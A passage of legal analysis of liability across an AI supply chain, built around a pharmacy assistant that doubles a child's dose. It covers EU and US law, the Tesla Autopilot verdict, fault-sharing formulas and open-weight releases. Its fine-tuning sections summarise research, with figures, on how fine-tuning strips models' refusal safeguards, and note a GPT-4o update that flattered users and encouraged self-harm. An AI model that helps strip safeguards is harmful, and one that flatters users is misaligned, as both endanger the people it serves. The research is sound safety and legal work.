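The AI Act does little for an injured person, since its fines go to the state. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, partly fills that gap. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still apply to older products. Liability is strict, so a claimant need not prove carelessness.

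Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product even when it is not part of a machine, unlike in Britain. Lerch (2023), in *All Agents Created Equal?*, called this change unspectacular when the Commission proposed it, because lawyers already widely accepted the idea. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a court judging whether a product is defective must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after release. Customers can be expected to ask a pharmacy assistant about every strength on the shelf, so an assistant that doubles the dose for one strength is defective, even if each company's own contribution was sound. The directive therefore handles combined risks more simply than negligence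 does. The maker of the finished product is liable for the combination, and the family need not show which company should have spoken up.

That makes B liable as manufacturer, and C as well if it sells the assistant under its own name. A is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the assistant defective. A could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in B's design of the finished product or in B's instructions, and it would certainly cite the dialogues. A could not use the defence that the defect was undiscoverable with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, because A had found the model's tendency in its own tests.

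In a liability claim, the court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the company has to prove otherwise. Compliance does not create a presumption that the product is free of defects. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible, and must presume a defect if the company refuses.

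When several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly liable. The family can claim the whole sum from whichever company is easiest to sue or most likely to be able to pay. That company can then recover the others' shares under national law. However, a manufacturer that builds in a small firm's software can make a binding agreement in advance not to recover that firm's share. The EU included this exception so that start-ups could sell components to large manufacturers without risking ruin.

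A third party's mistake does not reduce what a liable company owes the victim. The company can owe less, or even nothing, if the victim or someone for whom the victim is responsible was also at fault. In the syrup case, the child is the victim and is not responsible for the parent. On the directive's wording, the parent who failed to read the label is therefore a third party, and the child's claim is not reduced. An adult who took the wrong dose after ignoring a clear label might receive less.

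Contracts between the companies cannot change the family's claim. The directive forbids a company to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, and the family never agreed to A's terms with B. If those terms make B bear all losses, A may still have to pay the family first and then try to recover the money from B.

The directive applies to manufacturers and, in some cases, to importers and sellers. If C only used B's assistant at its counters, a claim against C would normally rest on national negligence or contract law. The Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

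### American statutes on developers and deployers

No federal law in the United States divides duties in this way. Colorado was the first state to try. Its 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A company that met the listed duties, such as giving deployers documentation or assessing a system's impact, would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Legislators postponed the act to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care. It requires developers to give deployers documentation about automated decision systems, and deployers to tell people when such a system plays a part in important decisions about them. It would not cover the syrup example, since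 a dosing answer is not a decision about someone's job, loan or housing.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Nissenbaum described this defence thirty years ago as blaming the computer. A defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. A could not argue in a Californian court that the model generated the dose autonomously, but it could argue that B and C should have caught the error. The statute does not settle how a jury should divide the blame among the three.

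The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would come closer to the European approach. Injured people could sue AI developers in federal court for defective design, missing warnings or broken promises about a product. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The RISE Act would instead protect developers whose professional customers had the right documents. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

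In the meantime, American courts apply older legal categories. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), as Blycha and colleagues report, the court allowed a claim that the vendor of an AI tool for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. A supplier can therefore face a claim alongside its customers, even when the customers do the hiring. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, overstates the ruling by saying that the court held a company liable for the AI system.

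### One verdict, two ways of sharing it

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee later testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to brake for an obstacle.

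In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found on 1 August 2025 that the car's design was defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate. It put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, and valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share of this compensation was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said on the day of the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left Tesla to take its case to the federal appeals court.

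Florida has largely abolished joint liability for negligence, so each party owes only its own percentage. Many other places would have let the victims collect the full compensation from Tesla. McGee, the driver, had settled with the victims before the trial. If he had not settled and could have paid only $1 million, the victims would have lost the rest of his share under Florida's rule, but could have collected it from Tesla under joint liability.

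| Compensation only | Each party owes its own share | Joint liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla pays the victims | $42.57 million | $129 million |
| The driver pays | $1 million to the victims | $1 million to Tesla |
| The victims receive | $43.57 million | $129 million |
| Tesla bears in the end | $42.57 million | $128 million |

Both columns use the jury's percentages and differ only in who bears the $85.43 million that the driver cannot pay. Under Florida's rule the victims never receive that money. Under joint liability Tesla pays it, even though the jury assigned that share of the fault to the driver. This is hard on a company with a small share of the fault, but Tesla could choose its warnings, design and insurance, while a woman standing beside a parked car had no control over them.

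A supply chain has the same problem when one company becomes insolvent. Suppose the child's injury costs €300,000, and a German court holds A, B and C jointly liable and sets their shares at 10, 50 and 40 per cent. A would normally pay €30,000, B €150,000 and C €120,000. If B is bankrupt, the German Civil Code makes the others cover its share. Dividing B's €150,000 in the ratio of 10 to 40 adds €30,000 to A's share and €120,000 to C's, so A pays €60,000 and C €240,000, twice what each would have paid if B were solvent. Under joint liability, a company depends on its partners' solvency as well as their care, so both A and C have a reason to check that B carries insurance.

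### When nobody can measure the contributions

The Miami jury had to divide fault between one driver and one manufacturer. Dividing it among a base developer, a fine-tuner and a deployer is harder, because nobody can separate their contributions to an answer. Hilbert lists how much each of many contributors owes among the gaps in present law.

The simplest solution is to split the loss equally. German law starts from equal shares among jointly liable parties and departs from them when there is a reason to, such as a difference in fault. Equal shares are easy to calculate, but A would pay as much as C for a mistake that C could have found in an afternoon with its own product list.

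A court might instead borrow market-share liability. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, though she could not tell which of them had made the pills her mother took. Each had to pay according to its share of the market unless it could show that it had not made those pills. This rule suits cases in which many firms sell the same product and only one of them caused the harm. In the syrup case, the family knows which companies were involved, and market share would not indicate how much each contributed to the harm.

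Hilbert proposes tracing the human choices behind an AI system, from the goal its developers set in training to the user's prompt, and grading each party by how specific its intention was and how far it could foresee the harm. In the pharmacy example, this would place more responsibility on B and C, who chose to give dosing advice, than on A, who built a general tool. That seems roughly right, but a party can make a specific choice carefully, and the method only ranks the parties, so a court would still have to turn the ranking into percentages.

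Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, use a formula from game theory, the Shapley value. It averages how much loss each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined in. Suppose the faulty assistant injures several children at a total cost of €300,000. If A had been careful, the failings of B and C would still have caused €240,000 of this. If either B or C had been careful, there would have been no loss at all. The three companies can turn careless in six different orders. A adds €60,000 in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the others. B adds €300,000 in the two orders where it comes last, €240,000 in the one where it follows C and precedes A, and nothing in the rest. C's position mirrors B's. The shares are therefore

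A: (2 × €60,000) ÷ 6 = €20,000

B and C: (2 × €300,000 + €240,000) ÷ 6 = €140,000 each.

The result looks fair, and the calculation is easy once someone has supplied the figures. But those figures depend on what would have happened if each company had behaved differently. Engineers could rerun the saved questions on a corrected model, but they could not test how B would have reacted to a warning that A never sent. The formula also measures only how much of the loss each party caused, whereas courts usually consider how blameworthy each party was as well. It would work best as a check on a judge's estimate.

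### What an indemnity covers

Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing beforehand how to share losses. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses if a certain kind of claim arises. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to protect certain business customers against copyright claims over their AI products. These promises had conditions, such as Microsoft's requirement that customers keep its content filters on. None of the three promises covered harm to a child given the wrong dose. A supplier's terms can also require the customer to indemnify the supplier against claims that arise from the customer's own application.

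B should therefore check what A's indemnity leaves out. A promise to cover copyright claims is not evidence that A has tested the model for medical use. A promise to pay for dosing errors would be more informative, because A would be risking its own money on the model's behaviour. But it could also make B careless, since B would no longer pay for errors it could have found by testing. A could reduce that risk by covering losses only if B runs agreed tests and keeps the results, or by having B pay the first part of any loss.

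## Fine-tuning: when the base developer's precautions stop counting

Before releasing a model, a base developer normally trains it to refuse dangerous requests and tests whether it does. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the developer's test results are for a different model from the one the fine-tuning firm's customers use. In the pharmacy example, B fine-tuned A's model and sold the result to C. How much of A's safety work could B still rely on?

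A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its parameters determine how probable each next token is. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters so that the answers in the new training data become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe this as a search for the change Δθ to the existing parameters θ that minimises

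−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where, for each example *i*, *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *a* the desired answer. The formula has no term for keeping earlier behaviour. If a change makes B's pharmacy answers more probable and also weakens the model's refusals, the training counts it as an improvement. Many firms use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. That limits how far the model can move, but the goal of the training is the same.

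### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen by accident. They fine-tuned two models with one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

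| Model and data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The same study confirmed that people can also use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards on purpose.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council repeated the experiment with two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They trained each model five times on each dataset, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. On a test of 440 unsafe requests, harmfulness rose substantially in every case. When they instead trained the Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, harmfulness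 rose far less, which suggests that most of the increase comes from the new content rather than from the training process itself.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent. When they used LoRA instead, the Llama model's rate fell to 2.4 per cent after 100 examples but reached 44.8 per cent after 5,000.

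Full fine-tuning on the 100 examples also reduced the Llama model's score on a general knowledge test from 69 to 55 per cent. A firm that saw such a drop would probably change its settings, so the 75 per cent figure looks worse than typical. Still, the LoRA model kept nearly all of its knowledge after 5,000 examples and gave unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful requests. A firm that tested only its model's general knowledge would have missed the unsafe answers.

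### Why refusals are easy to lose

Guo and colleagues think that safety training mostly teaches a model to connect requests it already recognises as harmful to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disturbs this connection near the model's output. Inside a fine-tuned model, they found that the signal for refusing was still present but the signal for complying had become stronger. Copying in the last layer's state at the start of the answer from the model before fine-tuning recovered 96.9 per cent of the lost preference for refusing. After a 100-example fine-tuning run, training on ten examples of refusals brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. *DataShield* (2026) similarly reports that a fine-tuned model still detects harm but has become more compliant in general.

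*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) instead treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises further theories, including that safety training shapes only the first few tokens of an answer, and that a model easily reverts towards what it learned in its much longer original training.

These theories are partly compatible, and a court would not have to choose between them. Under any of them, B could weaken A's safeguards by fine-tuning on data that contain nothing objectionable. Removing suspicious examples would help little. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless examples selected to conflict least with its safety training, and it still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful requests.

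### Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) object that many earlier experiments used arbitrary training settings. Working for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, they trained four models with LoRA on five datasets. For four of the datasets, they could check whether the answers were correct, so they could choose the most accurate version, as a company would. They then asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions.

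Fine-tuning reduced harmful answers in some cases and increased them in others. Training on school mathematics cut the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of harmful answers from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, while training on yes-or-no reading questions raised a small Llama model's rate from 9.4 to 17.1 per cent. The result could also depend on the test, as a larger Llama model trained on mathematics looked safer than the original on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another.

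Some apparent failures were measurement errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered unsafe questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as harmful.

Medical fine-tuning, the closest match to B's work, has a mostly poor safety record. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in conversation, compared two Qwen3 models with versions that others had fine-tuned on medicine. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than its base model on every safety-relevant measure, including handling contradictions. According to *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), training for medical exam questions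 lowered scores on a truthfulness test under all the standard methods of selecting data. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its base models, while three others were less safe.

Most of these experiments measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A parent's question about fever syrup is not a harmful request, so those experiments do not show that fine-tuning causes a model to give wrong doses. The results on truthfulness and contradictions come closer to showing this. The experiments do establish that fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to the new data, and that nobody can tell the direction or size of the change without measuring it.

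### The duty to test again

B must therefore not assume that A's test results hold for the assistant. If B altered the model, testing the altered version was never A's task, so B has nobody else to rely on for it. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software for measuring and repairing the losses caused by fine-tuning. It likewise says that the developer that did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure these losses, because they exist only in its version.

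B could hardly plead ignorance either, since researchers have known about the problem since 2023. This helps A a little, because American courts do not require a supplier to tell a trained technician what the whole trade knows. A could use that defense for the general fragility of refusals, but not for its own model's tendency to answer questions that lack a detail, which nobody outside A knew about.

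When B tests again, it should at least run the same tests, with the same settings, on A's original model and on its own version. B cannot simply compare its score with one A published, because small differences in settings affect the results. Fraser and colleagues found that two models trained identically except for the random seed could score 0.73 and 0.82 for harmfulness. B should therefore test the exact version it will deliver, and test again whenever it retrains the assistant or A replaces the base model. The Canadian results are also a reason to use more than one set of questions and to have a person read some of the answers.

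A high refusal rate can also be misleading. Seth and colleagues count it as an error when a model refuses a harmless question that merely sounds alarming, and they report these errors separately. This matters in a pharmacy, where an assistant that refused to discuss overdoses would be useless to a parent whose child had just swallowed too much medicine.

If the test reveals a loss, B can often do something about it, but some remedies work better than others. The ten examples that Guo and colleagues used were enough on their test. When Qi and colleagues mixed between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8 to about 20 per cent, still far above the original 5.5. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA, a method that restricts changes to the parts of a model that matter for safety. It usually reduced harmful answers, but it often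 reduced accuracy too, and it made one Qwen model both more harmful and less accurate. B therefore has to test the model again after a repair.

B needs to know which of A's results it is depending on and whether they still hold after fine-tuning, but it does not have to repeat everything A did before release. A can make checking much easier by giving B its test questions along with the scores. If A keeps the questions secret, B will have to use public tests, and A will find it harder to argue that it reasonably relied on B to find a fault.

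### When the base developer runs the training

If the fine-tuning takes place on A's servers, B supplies only the dialogues and never holds the parameters. A can then inspect both the data and the finished model, so it has less excuse for relying on B.

A must not treat harmless data as proof of a safe result. *DataShield* cites findings that the usual filters for toxic content, including OpenAI's, miss the ordinary-looking examples that weaken a model's safety. Those examples contain nothing toxic to detect. Screening still catches some customers with bad intentions, but A learns little from it about B, whose intentions are good. Qi and colleagues note that inspecting a customer's data also raises confidentiality problems.

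A test of the finished model is more informative. A already has the original model and the questions, so it could test every customer's model automatically before making it available. Qi and colleagues recommend such an audit and would withhold any model that fails. A could also mix its own safety examples into each customer's data. B has fewer options on a hosted service. In 2023, OpenAI let Qi and colleagues choose only one training setting, the number of passes through the data. Several of the repair methods in Seth and colleagues' library also need direct access to the parameters.

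It is sensible for A to check that its general safeguards still work, and for B to check that the assistant is fit for pharmacies. A may assume that B knows its trade and will test how the assistant handles doses, provided that A has told B what A's audit covers. If A tells B only "safety check passed", B may assume that the audit covered more than it did.

A's position weakens further if its screening shows that every dialogue concerns medicines for children, or if complaints come in. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg's study of how EU law treats altered models, cites a 2013 German ruling on Google's automatic search suggestions. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to take reasonable steps once it knew that its system was producing defamatory suggestions. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same reasoning to language models, which also complete text automatically.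 They add that, under the new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability for a defect by citing a later substantial modification that was within its control. B could argue that training on A's servers was within A's control.

### A third of the original computing power

Under the EU's AI Act, fine-tuning rarely makes a firm the provider of a new model. The European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 treat a firm as a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* notes. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission uses computing power as an indicator of such a change. A firm counts as a provider if its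 training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose A's model has 8 billion parameters and A trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the computing power for training at six operations per parameter per token, so A used about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

and the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. B has 20,000 dialogues of 500 tokens each, 10 million tokens in all, and goes through them three times. If B trains all the parameters, it uses

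6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷) = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That is 1/500,000 of what A used. To cross the threshold with three passes, B would need more than three billion dialogues. If B could not find or estimate A's figure, the guidelines would instead set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model, according to Freshfields, and B's fine-tuning would still be about 23,000 times too small. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

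The criterion is a very poor measure of danger because it counts the computing power used to change a model, and a small amount can have a large effect. Guo and colleagues trained a model on 100 examples, going through them five times. Even at 500 tokens per example, that is 250,000 tokens, one 60-millionth of the 15 trillion in A's training. Afterwards, the model answered three-quarters of the harmful requests unsafely.

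The threshold is easier to defend as a rule about paperwork. It is predictable, a small firm can check it quickly, and it keeps thousands of firms from taking on a model provider's duties just for adjusting a chatbot's tone. It also leaves other duties in place. B may be the provider of a high-risk system under separate rules in the Act, and its duty of care towards the child does not depend on how much computing it used for fine-tuning.

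Even as a rule about paperwork, the threshold leaves a gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes that the guidelines do not settle who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. By implication, the original provider remains responsible, although it did not make the change and may not know about it. Perhaps nobody has to update the model's documents, in which case C could receive documents that were accurate for the original model but do not describe how the modified one behaves. A modest duty for every professional fine-tuner to record what it changed and retested would fill this gap without making each one a full provider. This duty would not be much lighter than that of firms above the threshold, which have to document only their own modifications (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025).

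### Two proposals for judging a modification

Hacker and Holweg, who wrote about a draft of the one-third rule, would keep it but add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. The modifier would have to think through the consequences of its change for everyone affected. The test borrows from an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. If the scan revealed a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider however little computing power it used. Hacker and Holweg argue that it should then also count as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, so that both laws use the same threshold.

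Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, starts from the act of fine-tuning. Zhang argues that liability rules wrongly treat it as an ordinary use of a model, when it actually reconfigures the model's capabilities by changing the limits of its behaviour, its risks and its fitness for a particular use. The proposed liability has five elements:

- Responsibility follows control over the model's capabilities.
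- The duty of care lasts for the whole life of the fine-tuned model.
- Separate rules cover liability for the training data.
- An objective standard determines which expansions of capability the fine-tuner should have foreseen.
- The fine-tuner must disclose risks and keep records.

Both proposals treat a fine-tuner as more than a customer, but they differ on how many fine-tuners should carry heavier duties. Hacker and Holweg regard most small adjustments as insubstantial, and leave the firms that make them to the general law of negligence. Zhang applies duties to anyone who fine-tunes. The experiments give Zhang's approach some support, because a firm may not know that its adjustment was substantial until it has tested the result. A scan limited to thinking about the data would have missed the effect of 100 harmless examples. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that small changes can have unexpected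 effects, but their procedure would need to include testing to catch them.

Zhang's term "capability reconfiguration" doesn't quite fit Guo and colleagues' experiments, in which the model could already give harmful answers and fine-tuning removed a barrier to doing so. This affects how to divide the blame, because A, the base developer, created the ability and B, the fine-tuner, removed the barrier. Zhang's emphasis on control would place most of the responsibility on B. That is reasonable if B could test the result, but less so if A ran the training and gave B little to adjust.

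### What this means for B

B falls far below the Commission's threshold, so it would not become the provider of a new model. Under Hacker and Holweg's test it probably would. They give well-curated company data as an example of something that usually causes no concern, and B's dialogues were accurate. But a scan should cover the consequences of the assistant getting a dose wrong, which may include serious harm to a child. Zhang's framework applies to B more directly, because B kept no record of which products its dialogues covered. The syrup case also fits "deployment mismatch", one of the typical risks on Zhang's list, quite well.

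To divide liability between A and B, Hacker and Holweg would put the same questions to the original and the altered model. If only the altered model produces the harmful answer, the modifier alone is liable. If the original produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original provider is liable, and both are liable if both contributed. Suppose an expert asks each model about the fever syrup 200 times, in different words and without mentioning the strength:

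| Result in 200 questions | A's model | B's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers without asking for the strength | 120 | 190 |
| Gives double the correct dose | 2 | 180 |

The first row shows that A's model was already guessing and that B's dialogues taught it which guess to make. The second row alone would make B look solely responsible. If the expert counted only the wrong doses, they would miss A's contribution, so the comparison has to include the behaviour that led to the error as well as the error. The comparison cannot show whether anyone was careless, because that depends on what A and B knew and what testing would have cost them.

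Repeating only the usual refusal tests would have taught B nothing about the syrup. B could have seen that its assistant asked for missing details even less often than A's model did if A had shared its test of incomplete questions. Only a test that covered every strength on sale would have revealed the doubled dose, and B needed C's product list to run it.

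## Open-weight releases: relying on unknown parties

Until now, A has known that B exists. Suppose A uploads its model's parameters to Hugging Face, and B downloads them without telling anyone. B fine-tunes the model on its own machines and sells the assistant to C as before. A may not learn about the pharmacy until the family's lawyers contact it. A and B may also be under different legal systems, since most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

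### What a release takes away

A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can choose its customers, negotiate contracts with them, monitor how they use the model, fix a fault for everyone at once and, in the worst case, withdraw the model.

A public release removes all five of these powers. Anyone can download the model, under a standard licence that nobody negotiates, and run it on machines that A cannot see. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to fetch it, and A cannot recall the copies people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b,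 which people download from Hugging Face over three million times a month.

B has some advantages over a customer of a closed model. Its copy stays the same until B changes it, so A's updates do not invalidate B's test results. B can also keep its dialogues on its own machines and use repair methods that need access to the parameters.

### The reliance test with a stranger

One party may be able to rely on another it does not know, since the principle of reliance began with drivers who had never met. But drivers need a licence, follow the same traffic rules and can see each other's cars. Nobody needs a licence to fine-tune a model, and A cannot see who is doing it.

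| Condition | May A rely on whoever downloads the model? |
| --- | --- |
| Separate tasks | Partly. The law gives firms like B duties of their own, but a hobbyist may have accepted no task at all. |
| Own part done carefully | This depends on what A did before the release. |
| Partner qualified | No. A does not know who the partner is. |
| No concrete sign of error | Not for downloaders as a group, because A knows that some of them will misuse the model. |
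| Plausible on its face | No. A receives nothing back that it could look at. |

The fourth answer is debatable. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. A learns something from this about downloaders in general but nothing about B. The German courts look for signs that a particular partner has made a mistake, and A has none. Lord Uthwatt's rule in *Upson*, that a driver must allow for the follies that experience shows to be common, suits a release better, because A makes one decision for all downloaders and cannot treat B differently from a criminal.

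Assuming that users would be careful is therefore not a good defence for A. That does not make A liable, but A has to justify the release by its own precautions.

B is better placed to rely on A, because it knows who made the model and can test it. But the two companies never talk, so they cannot compare plans as the surgeon and the anaesthetist should have done before the operating-theatre fire. A can only publish what it knows and hope that B reads it, while B must work out alone which of its plans might clash with the model.

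### Whether the terms travel with the files

A can release its model with a licence and a model card, which describes what the model does and where it fails. These documents help only if they reach people further down the chain. Three large studies have traced what happens to the documents on Hugging Face and on GitHub, where programmers publish applications.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranges 1.86 million models into family trees, in which a model's children are the versions others made from it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows licences from datasets through models into applications. A second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), covers permissive licences, which require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice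 in copies.

| Study | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laufer and colleagues | 320,065 links from a model to its derivative | The licence changed in 15% of cases, usually to looser terms. The derivative's model card was about half as long. |
| Jewitt and colleagues (2025) | 362,424 links from a model to an application | 35.5% conflicted with the model's licence. Only 0.4% of applications kept the terms of AI-specific licences. |
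| Jewitt and colleagues (2026) | 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application | Of the models labelled as permissive, 95.8% lacked the licence text. Where a model had complete notices, 5.75% of applications kept them. |

The 0.4 per cent matters most here because AI-specific licences are the ones that restrict how people may use a model. The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement. Laufer and colleagues found that when its terms change between parent and child models, they are most often replaced by standard licences with no such rules. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) shows that models whose licences include acceptable-use policies make up a growing share of downloads, so developers are writing more conditions that almost nobody passes on.

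The 35.5 per cent figure depends on how one reads the licences. When the researchers applied the rules of an EU licensing tool that does not account for AI-specific terms, the rate on the same links was 3.2 per cent. An application that only fetches a model from Hugging Face when it runs may also not be redistributing it. None of the studies measured injuries, and a copyright notice would not have helped the child. But if programmers rarely keep a notice that they only have to copy, A can hardly expect them to rewrite its safety warnings for their own customers.

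Model documentation is often poor. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, of which 14 per cent had documentation disclosing their training data and 18 per cent had information about bias. About 30 per cent of the derivative models that Laufer and colleagues studied had model cards whose wording showed that software had generated the text.

These figures would count against A under the Californian rule in *Webb*. A public warning about the model's habit of answering incomplete questions would meet the first requirement, at least for those who read it. But A cannot have relied on a buyer it had never heard of to pass the warning on, and it could have known how rarely such information is passed on. In A's favour, the original card stays online, so C could read it if B disclosed which model it had used, whereas the workers who handled asbestos pipe had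 no comparable source to consult.

### What A can do before release

A developer loses control of an open-weight model on release, so it has to take most of its precautions beforehand. One is to test how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it to cause harm. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the effects of deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release.

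In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open-weight models. On OpenAI's biology tests, the enhanced version beat o3 once, by one point, and otherwise did worse. It was generally slightly ahead of the other open-weight models. In hacking, neither the enhanced gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, and the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

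The comparison has flaws that could bias it in either direction. The researchers did not enhance the other open-weight models in the same way, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. They also used fairly simple tools and small training sets, so they may have underestimated what a determined adversary could achieve. The results are also dated. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. We would therefore no longer learn much about a new release from knowing that it is weaker than o3, a model from April 2025.

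OpenAI's test covered malicious use, but B means well. A could add a cheaper test for careless customers by fine-tuning the model on several ordinary business datasets and checking what changes. If A had done this, it might have found that fine-tuning on narrow data makes the model guess more often.

A second precaution is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without texts on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They still knew little about the removed topics after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant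 text. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant to such training as earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it.

But a filtered model could still use the missing information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, and the tests used multiple-choice questions on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's results were less encouraging. gpt-oss was trained on about half as much biology-related data as a comparable closed model, yet Wallace and colleagues found that it did about as well on biology tests. Filtering would not have helped the child either, because a pharmacy assistant needs to know about doses. The habit of guessing is a tendency rather than a body of knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works poorly against tendencies.

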